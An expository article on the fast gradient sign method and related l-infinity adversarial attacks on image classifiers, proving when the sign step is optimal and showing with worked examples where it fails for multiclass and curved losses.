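# The Fast Gradient Sign Method: Whether It Is Optimal or Necessary for L-Infinity Attacks, and What Single-Step Attacks Show About Robustness

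## The l-infinity attack problem and the attacks compared

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Usually it is a photograph that a classifier labels correctly until an attacker changes its pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term and used a slow search to produce such inputs for every network it studied. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient. FGSM moves every input value up or down by the same small amount, using only the sign of each gradient entry to choose the direction.

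### The loss, its gradient and the budget

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each class. The loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label $y$. The common cross-entropy loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is about 0.11 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

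To do that, the attacker computes $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per input value, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that value alone increases slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes every entry with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The attack is then an optimisation problem over the perturbation $\delta$:

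$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

The l-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change made to any single input value, and the budget $\epsilon$ is the largest norm the attacker may use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the budget as the most each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels change. The allowed inputs fill a box around $x$. The second condition keeps the perturbed input a valid image.

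Many experiments on small colour images use $\epsilon = 8/255$. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts the values between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3 percent of the full range. A value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. On a 32-by-32 colour image, the attacker can change all 3,072 values in this way at once.

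Goodfellow and colleagues justified the l-infinity norm by arguing that a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because an 8-bit image discards any finer detail. Most budgets in use are much larger, and are justified on the grounds that people still see the same picture. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments on ImageNet photographs to 16 levels or fewer because viewers perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. But the norm is only a rough measure of visibility. Changing one pixel by $\epsilon$ has the same size under it as changing every pixel by $\epsilon$, and FGSM changes almost every pixel by that amount. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can exceed the budget many times over, even though a person would not notice the shift.

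The attacker wants a wrong label, but the problem above is to find a perturbation that gives a high loss. A high loss usually comes with a wrong label, though a perturbation can raise the loss a good deal and still leave the true class ranked first. None of the attacks below guarantees a misclassification, as Kurakin and colleagues point out.

### From a slow search to one gradient

Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label they wanted and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it, measuring size by the l2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance). No exact method was practical, so they minimised $c$ times the size of the perturbation plus the loss for the wanted label. They did this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses many gradients to estimate curvature. They tuned the weight $c$ by line search, so a single adversarial example took a series of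 full optimisations.

That was tolerable for a demonstration but not for training, where a model would need new adversarial examples at every update. Goodfellow and colleagues eliminated the search with two changes. They fixed the size of the perturbation in advance and asked how much it could increase the loss, and they replaced the loss with the linearised loss, an approximation that uses the loss's value and gradient at $x$ and ignores curvature. The best perturbation for the linearised loss under an l-infinity budget has a closed formula, proved in the next section, and this formula is the FGSM step.

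The attack worked better than such a crude approximation might suggest. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 produced error rates of 99.9 percent for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4 percent for a maxout network, a more capable model. This budget is much larger than 8/255, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

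### The update rules

All three attacks compared here share one piece of bookkeeping, a clipping function that pushes any stray value back inside both the budget and the valid pixel range. For a candidate input $z$, the clipped value at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(z)_i = \min\{\,1,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{\,0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; z_i\,\}\,\}.$$

FGSM takes one step of full size:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))\big).$$

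Suppose three pixels have values of 100, 3 and 250, with gradient entries of 0.002, −1.7 and 0.4, and the budget is 8 levels. FGSM moves the first pixel to 108, although the loss barely depends on it. The step would take the second to −5 and the third to 258, so clipping to the valid range sets them to 0 and 255. No clipping to the budget is needed, because a single step of $\epsilon$ cannot exceed it.

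The iterated version, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method" and which others call I-FGSM, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient at each point it reaches:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big).$$

In their experiments, each step moved every value by one level, and the number of steps was the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\,\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ counted in levels. A budget of 8 therefore gives 10 steps. If a value's gradient keeps the same sign throughout, the value reaches its limit after 8 steps and clipping holds it there for the other two. Unlike in FGSM, a value can also reverse direction if its gradient changes sign between steps.

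*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gives another way to stay within the budget: with $T$ steps, set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. The steps then add up to at most $\epsilon$, so no clipping is needed to enforce the budget. However, any value that reverses direction even once ends up changed by less than $\epsilon$. If one of ten steps goes the opposite way from the other nine, the total change is 80 percent of $\epsilon$.

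Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the name that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave to much the same procedure. "Projected" means that after each step the attack returns to the nearest allowed point, and when the allowed set is a box, clipping does exactly that. What PGD usually adds is a random start:

$$x_0 = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x + u), \qquad u_i \text{ drawn uniformly between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon,$$

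after which the update is that of I-FGSM. An attacker can also restart from several random points and keep the most damaging result. Usage is loose, and some papers write PGD for an attack with no random start at all. In CleverHans, a software library of attacks, the random start is simply an option that the user switches on or off, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

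| Attack | Starting point | Movement | Input gradients per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the clean input | one step of size ε | 1 |
| I-FGSM | the clean input | T steps of size α | T |
| PGD | usually a random point within the budget | T steps of size α, for each of R starts | T × R |

On a test set of 10,000 images, FGSM needs 10,000 gradients, ten-step I-FGSM needs 100,000, and ten-step PGD with ten starts needs 1,000,000. PGD with one step, $\alpha = \epsilon$ and no random start is FGSM, so the three attacks differ in how much computation they use on the same problem.

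### Targets, access and what counts as success

The rules above are untargeted, meaning that they push the input away from its true label and any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, so the step is subtracted instead of added. Its single-step form is $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y_{\mathrm{target}}))$. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because its 1,000 classes include several breeds of sled dog, and mistaking one for another is a minor error. Their target was the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

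The choice of target can matter as much as the number of steps. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ordinarily trained ImageNet network that classified about 78 percent of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8 levels, one step towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 27.2 percent, and repeated small steps towards the same class reduced it to 1.8 percent. Repeated steps with no target reduced it only to 26.4 percent, about the same as the single targeted step. So comparing FGSM with an iterated attack isolates the effect of iteration only if both use the same objective.

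Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the target model's own gradients. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, but only the gradients matter for the attacks here. A transfer attack doesn't need the target's gradients, because the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and then tries it on the target.

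Transfer is possible because different networks tend to share some of their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial digits for one small network and fed them to a smaller one, which got 20.3 percent of them wrong, compared with 100 percent for the network they were made for. Random noise of greater average size caused the smaller network no errors. An attack that does well on the network it was computed for need not transfer well. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) repeats the common view that iterated attacks beat single-step attacks in the white-box setting but transfer worse.

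Defenders want to know a model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Exact methods do not scale to large networks, as Croce and Hein (2019) note, so in practice researchers run attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly, which gives only an upper bound. If FGSM fools a model on 60 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 40 percent. If PGD then fools it on 15 of the remaining 40, the bound drops to 25 percent, and a better attack might lower it further.

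Adversarial training is the attempt to raise that number by training on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack problem from the start of this section, and training needs some approximate answer to it at every update. Here the price of an attack really bites. With $T$ gradient steps per attack, each update costs $T+1$ forward and backward passes where ordinary training costs one, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, count it. FGSM brings that down to two.

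### What "optimal" and "necessary" might mean

Goodfellow and colleagues called their step an "optimal" perturbation. Carlini and Wagner wrote two years later that FGSM "was designed to be fast, rather than optimal". Both are right, because Goodfellow and colleagues were referring to the linearised loss, while Carlini and Wagner were referring to how small a perturbation can be and still succeed.

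*Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?*, by Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues, examines the sign operation inside iterated attacks, mainly attacks meant to transfer. They replaced the sign step with a step proportional to the gradient (a raw-gradient step), which keeps the relative sizes of the entries, and reported higher success rates. When they conclude that FGSM is not optimal, they mean that the sign is not the best way to turn a gradient into an update. That finding does not contradict the claim about the linearised loss.

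At least five questions hide in the title, then, and they can have different answers:

- Does any perturbation within the budget raise the linearised loss more than the FGSM step does? This one is pure mathematics, and no experiment bears on it.
- Does any other single step, computed from the same one gradient, raise the true loss more? Now the curvature that the linearised loss leaves out comes into play.
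- Does any attack of any length, however many gradients it uses, find a worse input within the budget? This is the full attack problem, and the one on which robust accuracy depends.
- Does an attack need the sign at all, or would a raw-gradient step do as well or better? An attacker who holds the target's gradients and one who must rely on a surrogate may need different answers.
- Is it enough to test a model with FGSM? An attack can be a perfectly good way of finding adversarial examples on ordinary networks and still be a poor test of a defended one, particularly if the defence shows gradient masking, a state in which the model's local gradients fail to point to adversarial examples that exist nearby.

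## Why the sign step is optimal when the loss is linear

No perturbation within the budget raises the linearised loss more than the FGSM step does. The proof is short and works for any model that has a gradient. But the linearised loss only approximates the true loss. Curvature inside a neural network is one reason the two differ, but they can also differ without a neural network. With three or more classes, the sign step can fail even on a linear classifier.

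### The proof

Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L(x,y)$. The linearised loss at $x+\delta$ is $L(x,y) + g\cdot\delta$, where $g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. The first term is fixed, so the attacker wants the largest possible $g\cdot\delta$. For any $\delta$ within the budget,

$$g\cdot\delta \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \epsilon\sum_i |g_i| \;=\; \epsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

The first inequality holds because a product never exceeds the product of the absolute values, and the second because no $|\delta_i|$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The sum of the $|g_i|$ is the l1 norm of the gradient, $\|g\|_1$. The FGSM step sets $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which makes each term of the sum $\epsilon\,|g_i|$ and the total $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. This equals the upper bound, so no other perturbation within the budget gives a larger total.

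Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives the same upper bound from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the l-infinity norm of one times the l1 norm of the other. The l1 norm is the dual of the l-infinity norm, meaning that the l1 norm of $g$ is the largest value $g\cdot\delta$ can take when $\delta$ has l-infinity norm at most 1.

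The optimal step is simple because the attacker can choose the change to each input value separately. The linear loss is a sum with one term per value, and the l-infinity limit applies to each value on its own, so changing one value by the full $\epsilon$ leaves every other value as much room as before. The attacker should therefore raise a value by $\epsilon$ if its gradient entry is positive and lower it by $\epsilon$ if the entry is negative. The box of allowed inputs around a 32-by-32 colour image has $2^{3072}$ corners, and this rule finds the best one without comparing any two of them. The size of a gradient entry affects how much the loss increases but not which way to move the value, so a step that uses only the signs still gives the largest possible increase.

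Clipped FGSM is also optimal when pixel values must stay in the valid range. The range shortens the interval in which some values can move, but each value still has its own interval, and clipped FGSM moves the value to the end where the loss is higher.

Where a gradient entry is zero, the linearised loss does not depend on that pixel, so any change between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ gives the same loss. The usual convention, $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, leaves the pixel unchanged. The sign step is the only optimum if no entry is zero. If every entry is zero, all allowed perturbations give the same linearised loss, and FGSM returns the input unchanged.

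### A worked example, and what other norms change

If the gradient is $g = (3, -1, 0.1)$ and each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sign step is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the linearised loss by $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.41$. A raw-gradient step keeps the proportions of $g$, so it must be scaled down until its largest entry is 0.1. The result is roughly $(0.1, -0.033, 0.003)$, which raises the linearised loss by about 0.334. Both steps change the first pixel by the full 0.1, but the raw-gradient step uses only a third of the allowed change on the second pixel and almost none on the third.

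With three pixels, the raw-gradient step falls only modestly short of the sign step. The shortfall can be much larger when one gradient entry is far bigger than many others. Suppose that one of 3,072 entries equals 10 and the rest equal 1. The sign step increases the loss by $3081\,\epsilon$. The raw-gradient step, scaled to the same l-infinity norm, increases it by about $317\,\epsilon$, roughly a tenth as much, because it moves all the other pixels by only $\epsilon/10$. This difference may or may not matter in an attack that takes many steps.

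This result depends on the norm. An l2 limit fixes the total length of the step, so changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others, and the attacker should make larger changes where the gradient is larger. The best step is the gradient scaled to the allowed length, $\epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, for a gain of $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. An l1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker should put the whole change into the pixel with the largest gradient entry in absolute value, for a gain of $\epsilon \max_i |g_i|$. Meyer (2017) points out in *Notes on Maximization of Inner Products over Norm Balls* that this optimum may not be unique either, since several entries can tie for the largest.

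Here are the gains for the same three-entry gradient when each kind of step has to fit a limit of 0.1 under each norm:

| Step | l-infinity limit | l2 limit | l1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | **0.41** | 0.237 | 0.137 |
| Raw gradient | 0.334 | **0.316** | 0.244 |
| Largest entry only | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Each step is best under only one of the three limits. Under the l2 limit, the sign step raises the loss least, because it changes the third pixel as much as the first even though the third barely affects the loss. The sign step is therefore optimal under the l-infinity limit because that limit bounds each pixel separately, not because taking the sign is a better way to use a gradient in general.

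Pixel limits also complicate attacks more under the other norms. If an l2 or l1 step would brighten a pixel that is already white, clipping it wastes part of a shared budget that other pixels could have used. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) gives an exact procedure for finding the smallest l1 change that moves a linearised classifier to a chosen class. It sorts the gradient entries by size and, starting with the largest, pushes each pixel all the way to black or white until the chosen class ties with the original one. The last pixel moves only as far as needed to reach the tie.

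For the true loss, the sign step is only approximately optimal. According to a lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the loss after a sign step falls short of the best achievable loss by order $\epsilon^2$, and the same is true of the normalised gradient under an l2 limit. If the loss is smooth, halving a small budget therefore cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter, while the gain only halves. But the constant in this bound depends on curvature, so the lemma alone doesn't establish whether the shortfall is negligible at a budget such as 8/255.

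### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case both to derive an attack and to explain why adversarial examples exist, which many people had attributed to networks being too nonlinear. For a linear score $w\cdot x$, the best perturbation under the l-infinity limit changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, this equals $\epsilon m n$. The change to the score therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

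Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. One pixel can then shift the score by about 0.0003. All 3,072 values of a small colour image together can shift it by 0.96, and the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph by 47. (The formula in that part of the paper reads $\eta = \mathrm{sign}(w)$, without the $\epsilon$, but the stated growth of $\epsilon m n$ needs the step $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$.)

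The changes add up like this only if they all move the score in the same direction. If each value of the small image moved up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects would cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the typical shift in the score would be around 0.017, one fifty-fifth of what the sign step achieves. Consistent with this, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise gave little protection against FGSM. Maxout networks trained on digits with a random $\pm\epsilon$ added to every pixel had an error rate of 86.2 percent under FGSM, compared with 89.4 percent for a network trained without noise.

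Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument covers only how the perturbation's effect on the score grows with $n$. The clean image's score is also a sum over $n$ pixels. If the pixels and weights keep the same distributions, that score grows with $n$ too, and the ratio between the two stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 percent. To get 99 percent of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations with an l2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

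They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black for one class and all white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, which a person would also find ambiguous. Each of those 5,000 pixels must change by about 0.5, and the required change per pixel would be the same with 50 pixels or 5 million.

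Both sides are describing parts of one formula, which Chan gives for a two-class linear classifier with score $w\cdot x + b$. The smallest l-infinity perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has size

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the denominator grows with the number of inputs, but Tanay and Griffin point out that the numerator, the clean score, may grow just as fast. Their enlarged images favoured this argument, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so the clean score was bound to grow with the denominator. When the pixels' contributions to the clean score partly cancel, the score grows more slowly than the denominator, and extra dimensions do help the attacker. High dimension is therefore not enough by itself to make a linear model vulnerable. This does not affect the proof that the sign step is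 optimal under the l-infinity norm. Tanay and Griffin used a step along the gradient because they measured perturbations by the l2 norm, and for that norm it is the right choice.

### Two classes: where FGSM is exact

The loss of a classifier is never quite linear, even when its scores are. FGSM can still be exact. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, has labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ and the loss

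$$L(x,y) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x + b)}\big).$$

The quantity $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is the margin: positive if the model is right, and larger the more confident it is. The loss bends, but it always rises as the margin falls. To raise the loss as far as possible, the attacker therefore has to lower the margin as far as possible, and the margin is linear in $x$. The proof above applies to it with no approximation. The best step is $-\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is what FGSM computes, and the margin that remains is

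$$y(w\cdot x + b) - \epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The same expression appears in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), where it turns the two nested problems of adversarial training into one. A formula for the worst case means that nobody has to search for it. Theorists still use the shortcut: *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) generates its perturbations from the closed formula for a linear classifier, under both l2 and l-infinity limits. (Readers who check the formula in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper will find $y$ multiplying the budget term as well, which is correct only for $y = 1$.)

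Goodfellow and colleagues tested a case where the sign step is exactly optimal, using logistic regression to classify MNIST 3s and 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 percent of the clean digits and 99 percent of the digits perturbed with a budget of 0.25. Since no other perturbation within that budget does more damage, the remaining 1 percent is the model's robust accuracy, not just an upper bound on it. The attack uses only two perturbations, because every 3 gets the same pattern of pluses and minuses and every 7 gets the reverse.

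Goodfellow and colleagues thought a person would not recognise the pattern as related to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagreed and thought the weights looked much like the average 3 minus the average 7. They were not surprised that adding such an image at a clearly visible strength confuses a simple model.

The other attack results in the 2014 paper are for models where the formula is only an approximation. They include the MNIST error rates already given for a maxout network and a softmax classifier (logistic regression for several classes). The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15 percent wrong at a budget of 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks are close enough to linear for a linear attack to work. Their results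 for a shallow radial basis function network, a less linear model that is confident only near the examples it has stored, were consistent with this view. FGSM made that network misclassify 55.4 percent of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent.

These numbers describe small models from 2014 that were not trained to resist the attack. They show that one sign step was enough to break such models. They can't show that it was the best attack, because the softmax classifier's error rate was already 99.9 percent and a stronger attack could barely have raised it.

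### Three classes: where a linear model is not enough

The softmax classifier in those experiments is as linear as logistic regression, and yet FGSM is not exact for it. With several classes, the model computes one score $z_k$ per class and picks the highest. Let $d_k = z_k - z_y$ be the gap between a rival class $k$ and the true class $y$, so that $d_k$ is negative while the rival trails. The cross-entropy loss is then

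$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k\ne y} e^{d_k}\Big).$$

In a linear model, each gap is a linear function of the input. With only one rival, the loss depends only on that gap and increases with it, so the argument for logistic regression applies. With two or more rivals, the loss combines several gaps, and a change to the input may raise some while lowering others. The loss is then not a function of any single linear quantity.

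The gradient shows how the mixing works. As *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the prediction minus the target. For the input, this means that

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\ne y} p_k\, \nabla_x d_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives to rival $k$. Each rival gets a vote in proportion to its present probability. How far the rival could climb within the budget counts only through the slope of its gap, and a rival that starts well behind hardly counts at all.

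Consider an input with a single value and a budget of $\epsilon = 1$. Class a trails the true class by 3, and moving the input by +1 gains it 3.2. Class b trails by only 1, but the most it can gain is 0.9, by moving the input by −1. So $d_a = -3 + 3.2\,\delta$ and $d_b = -1 - 0.9\,\delta$. At the clean input the model gives the true class a probability of 0.705, b 0.260 and a 0.035. The gradient is

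$$0.035 \times 3.2 \;-\; 0.260 \times 0.9 \;\approx\; -0.12,$$

and FGSM moves the input to −1.

| Input moved by | Gap of class a | Gap of class b | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (FGSM) | −6.2 | −0.1 | 0.65 | correct |
| 0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.35 | correct |
| +1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | 0.86 | class a |

The attack fails because b ends up 0.1 behind, while the opposite move would have succeeded and produced a higher loss. FGSM chooses the wrong direction because the linearised loss predicts that moving to +1 will lower the loss by 0.12, when that move raises it by 0.51. The sign operation doesn't cause this error, since with one input value a raw-gradient step points the same way.

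More steps do not help an attack that starts from the clean input. As a function of $\delta$, the loss is a valley with its lowest point at about +0.18. The clean input lies on the left slope, so every small step moves further left, away from the adversarial example. A random start lands on the right slope about 41 percent of the time, so PGD with two random starts finds the adversarial example in about 65 percent of tries.

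A perturbation can also maximise the loss without causing a wrong answer. Suppose that three pixels have a budget of 0.1 each and two rival classes both trail the correct class by 0.6. The gradient of the first rival's score minus the correct class's is $(3, 3, -1)$, and the second rival's is $(3, -1, 3)$. The rivals have equal probabilities, so the loss gradient points along the sum, $(6, 2, 2)$, and FGSM raises all three pixels. Each rival gains 0.5 but still trails by 0.1, so the model still answers correctly. No other perturbation in the box gives a higher cross-entropy than this one, about 1.03. Yet raising the first two pixels and lowering the third would put the first rival ahead by 0.1, at a cross-entropy of only 0.96. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed the underlying difficulty, remarking that one perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes.

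For a linear model, the remedy is exact: take one sign step for each rival class. Each step ignores the loss and maximises a single gap,

$$\delta^{(k)} = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x d_k), \qquad \text{which raises } d_k \text{ to } d_k(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x d_k\|_1.$$

The model is wrong at some point in the box if and only if some rival class scores higher than the true class there. Each step maximizes the gap between one rival's score and the true class's score, so if the steps for all the rivals fail, no attack within the box can succeed. In the one-input example, the step for class a goes to +1 and succeeds. The steps must use the gaps themselves, because a targeted attack that lowers the cross-entropy for the chosen class mixes in the other classes again.

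Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used this idea in an iterated attack called MultiTargeted, which runs PGD on one gap at a time. They proved that it always finds an optimal attack on a linear model if it has at least one run per rival class. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, MultiTargeted succeeded on every input that an attacker could change to a wrong class. Ordinary PGD with two random starts succeeded on 96.16 percent of these inputs, and on 92.39 percent of those where only one of the two rival classes was reachable.

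Attacking each rival class separately takes nine attacks for a ten-class problem and 999 for ImageNet, though Gowal and colleagues also tried attacking only the few highest-ranked rivals. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, except where a network is linear throughout the box, but some of the benefit remains. Gowal and colleagues compared ordinary PGD with MultiTargeted, giving both the same number of gradients, on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 44.51 percent under PGD and 44.05 percent under MultiTargeted. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, PGD was the stronger attack, with accuracy at 88.21 percent compared with 88.43 percent under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST network being far from linear near the data, so that trying more starting points helped more than trying each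 rival.

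## Why one sign step is not optimal for a neural network

On a linear classifier with several classes, FGSM can fail because cross-entropy combines several scores, even though each score is linear in the input. In a neural network, the scores themselves are nonlinear. The gradient at the clean image describes the loss less accurately as the input moves away from that image, and FGSM never computes a second gradient to correct the first.

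### What curvature adds to the linearised loss

The linearised loss stops at the gradient term. The next term of the expansion gives a closer approximation:

$$L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which gradient entry $i$ changes as input value $j$ increases. FGSM's step is $\epsilon s$ with $s = \mathrm{sign}(g)$, so its gain is about

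$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\, s^{\top}Hs.$$

The term $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ is the increase in the linearised loss. FGSM increases the actual loss by more than this if the curvature term is positive and by less if it is negative. When it is negative, the shortfall grows with the square of the budget.

If the curvature is negative, with $c = -s^{\top}Hs$, a step of length $t$ in the sign direction changes the loss by $t\|g\|_1 - \tfrac12 c\,t^2$. This gain is largest at $t^* = \|g\|_1/c$ and falls back to zero at $2t^*$. If the budget exceeds $t^*$, a shorter step in the same direction would reach a higher loss than FGSM does. If it exceeds $2t^*$, FGSM lowers the loss.

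If $\|g\|_1 = 20$ and $c = 400$, the best step length is 0.05, about 13 of the 255 levels, which raises the loss by 0.5. With a budget of 8 levels, the linearised loss predicts a gain of 0.63, but FGSM achieves 0.43. With 16 levels, the predicted gain is 1.25 and FGSM achieves 0.47, less than stopping at 13 levels would gain. At 26 levels, the step slightly lowers the loss.

Curvature this large doesn't require any two pixels to interact strongly. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the predicted gain is a sum of 3,072 terms, while $s^{\top}Hs$ is a sum of about 9.4 million. An average of about −0.00004 per term is enough to make $c$ equal 400. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up therefore applies to the error in the linear approximation as well as to the attack.

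A linear loss always has a maximum at a corner of the allowed box, but a curved loss may not. With one pixel, a budget of 1 and a change in loss of $\delta - \delta^2$, FGSM moves to $\delta = 1$ and gains nothing, while the best point, $\delta = 0.5$, gains 0.25. Some corner is still best if the loss never bends downward as any one pixel changes with the others fixed. Even then, the attacker can't pick each pixel's sign separately, because the best direction for one pixel may depend on how the others change. Maximising a general quadratic over a box is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

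### A two-pixel example

Let two pixels have a budget of 1 each, and let the change in loss be exactly

$$\Delta L = \delta_1 + 0.1\,\delta_2 - \delta_1\delta_2.$$

At the clean input the gradient is $(1, 0.1)$. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to $(1, 1)$. The linearised loss predicts a gain of 1.1, but the product term subtracts 1, so the actual gain is 0.1.

A shorter sign step does better, with the gain along the diagonal peaking at about 0.30 at $(0.55, 0.55)$. But the direction is a bigger problem than the length. A raw-gradient step scaled to the same budget goes to $(1, 0.1)$ and gains $1 + 0.01 - 0.1 = 0.91$. The change in loss is linear in each pixel while the other stays fixed, so the largest gain in the box is at a corner. That corner is $(1, -1)$, where the gain is $1 - 0.1 + 1 = 1.9$.

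The iterated attack finds that corner. At any point, the gradient is $(1-\delta_2,\; 0.1-\delta_1)$. Sign steps of 0.25 from the clean input, with clipping to the budget, give this path:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point reached | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.21 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.15) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (1, −0.4) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.91 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.65) | (1, −0.5) | 1.45 |
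| 5 | (1.5, −0.9) | (1, −0.75) | 1.68 |
| 6 | (1.75, −0.9) | (1, −1) | 1.90 |

The first step moves the second pixel in the wrong direction, as FGSM does, but by a smaller amount. By the second step the gradient for that pixel has turned negative, so the attack reverses the pixel's direction. It needs six steps instead of four to cover the full distance because it has to undo the first move. An attack that divides its budget into four steps of 0.25 would stop at $(1, -0.5)$ with a gain of 1.45.

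A small gradient entry can easily change sign as the input moves. The second pixel's entry starts at 0.1 and turns negative once the first pixel has moved by a tenth of the budget. The first pixel's entry starts at 1, and no allowed change to the second pixel can make it negative. FGSM still moves both pixels by the full budget. The raw-gradient step does better here because it moves the second pixel by only 0.1, so the wrong sign has little effect.

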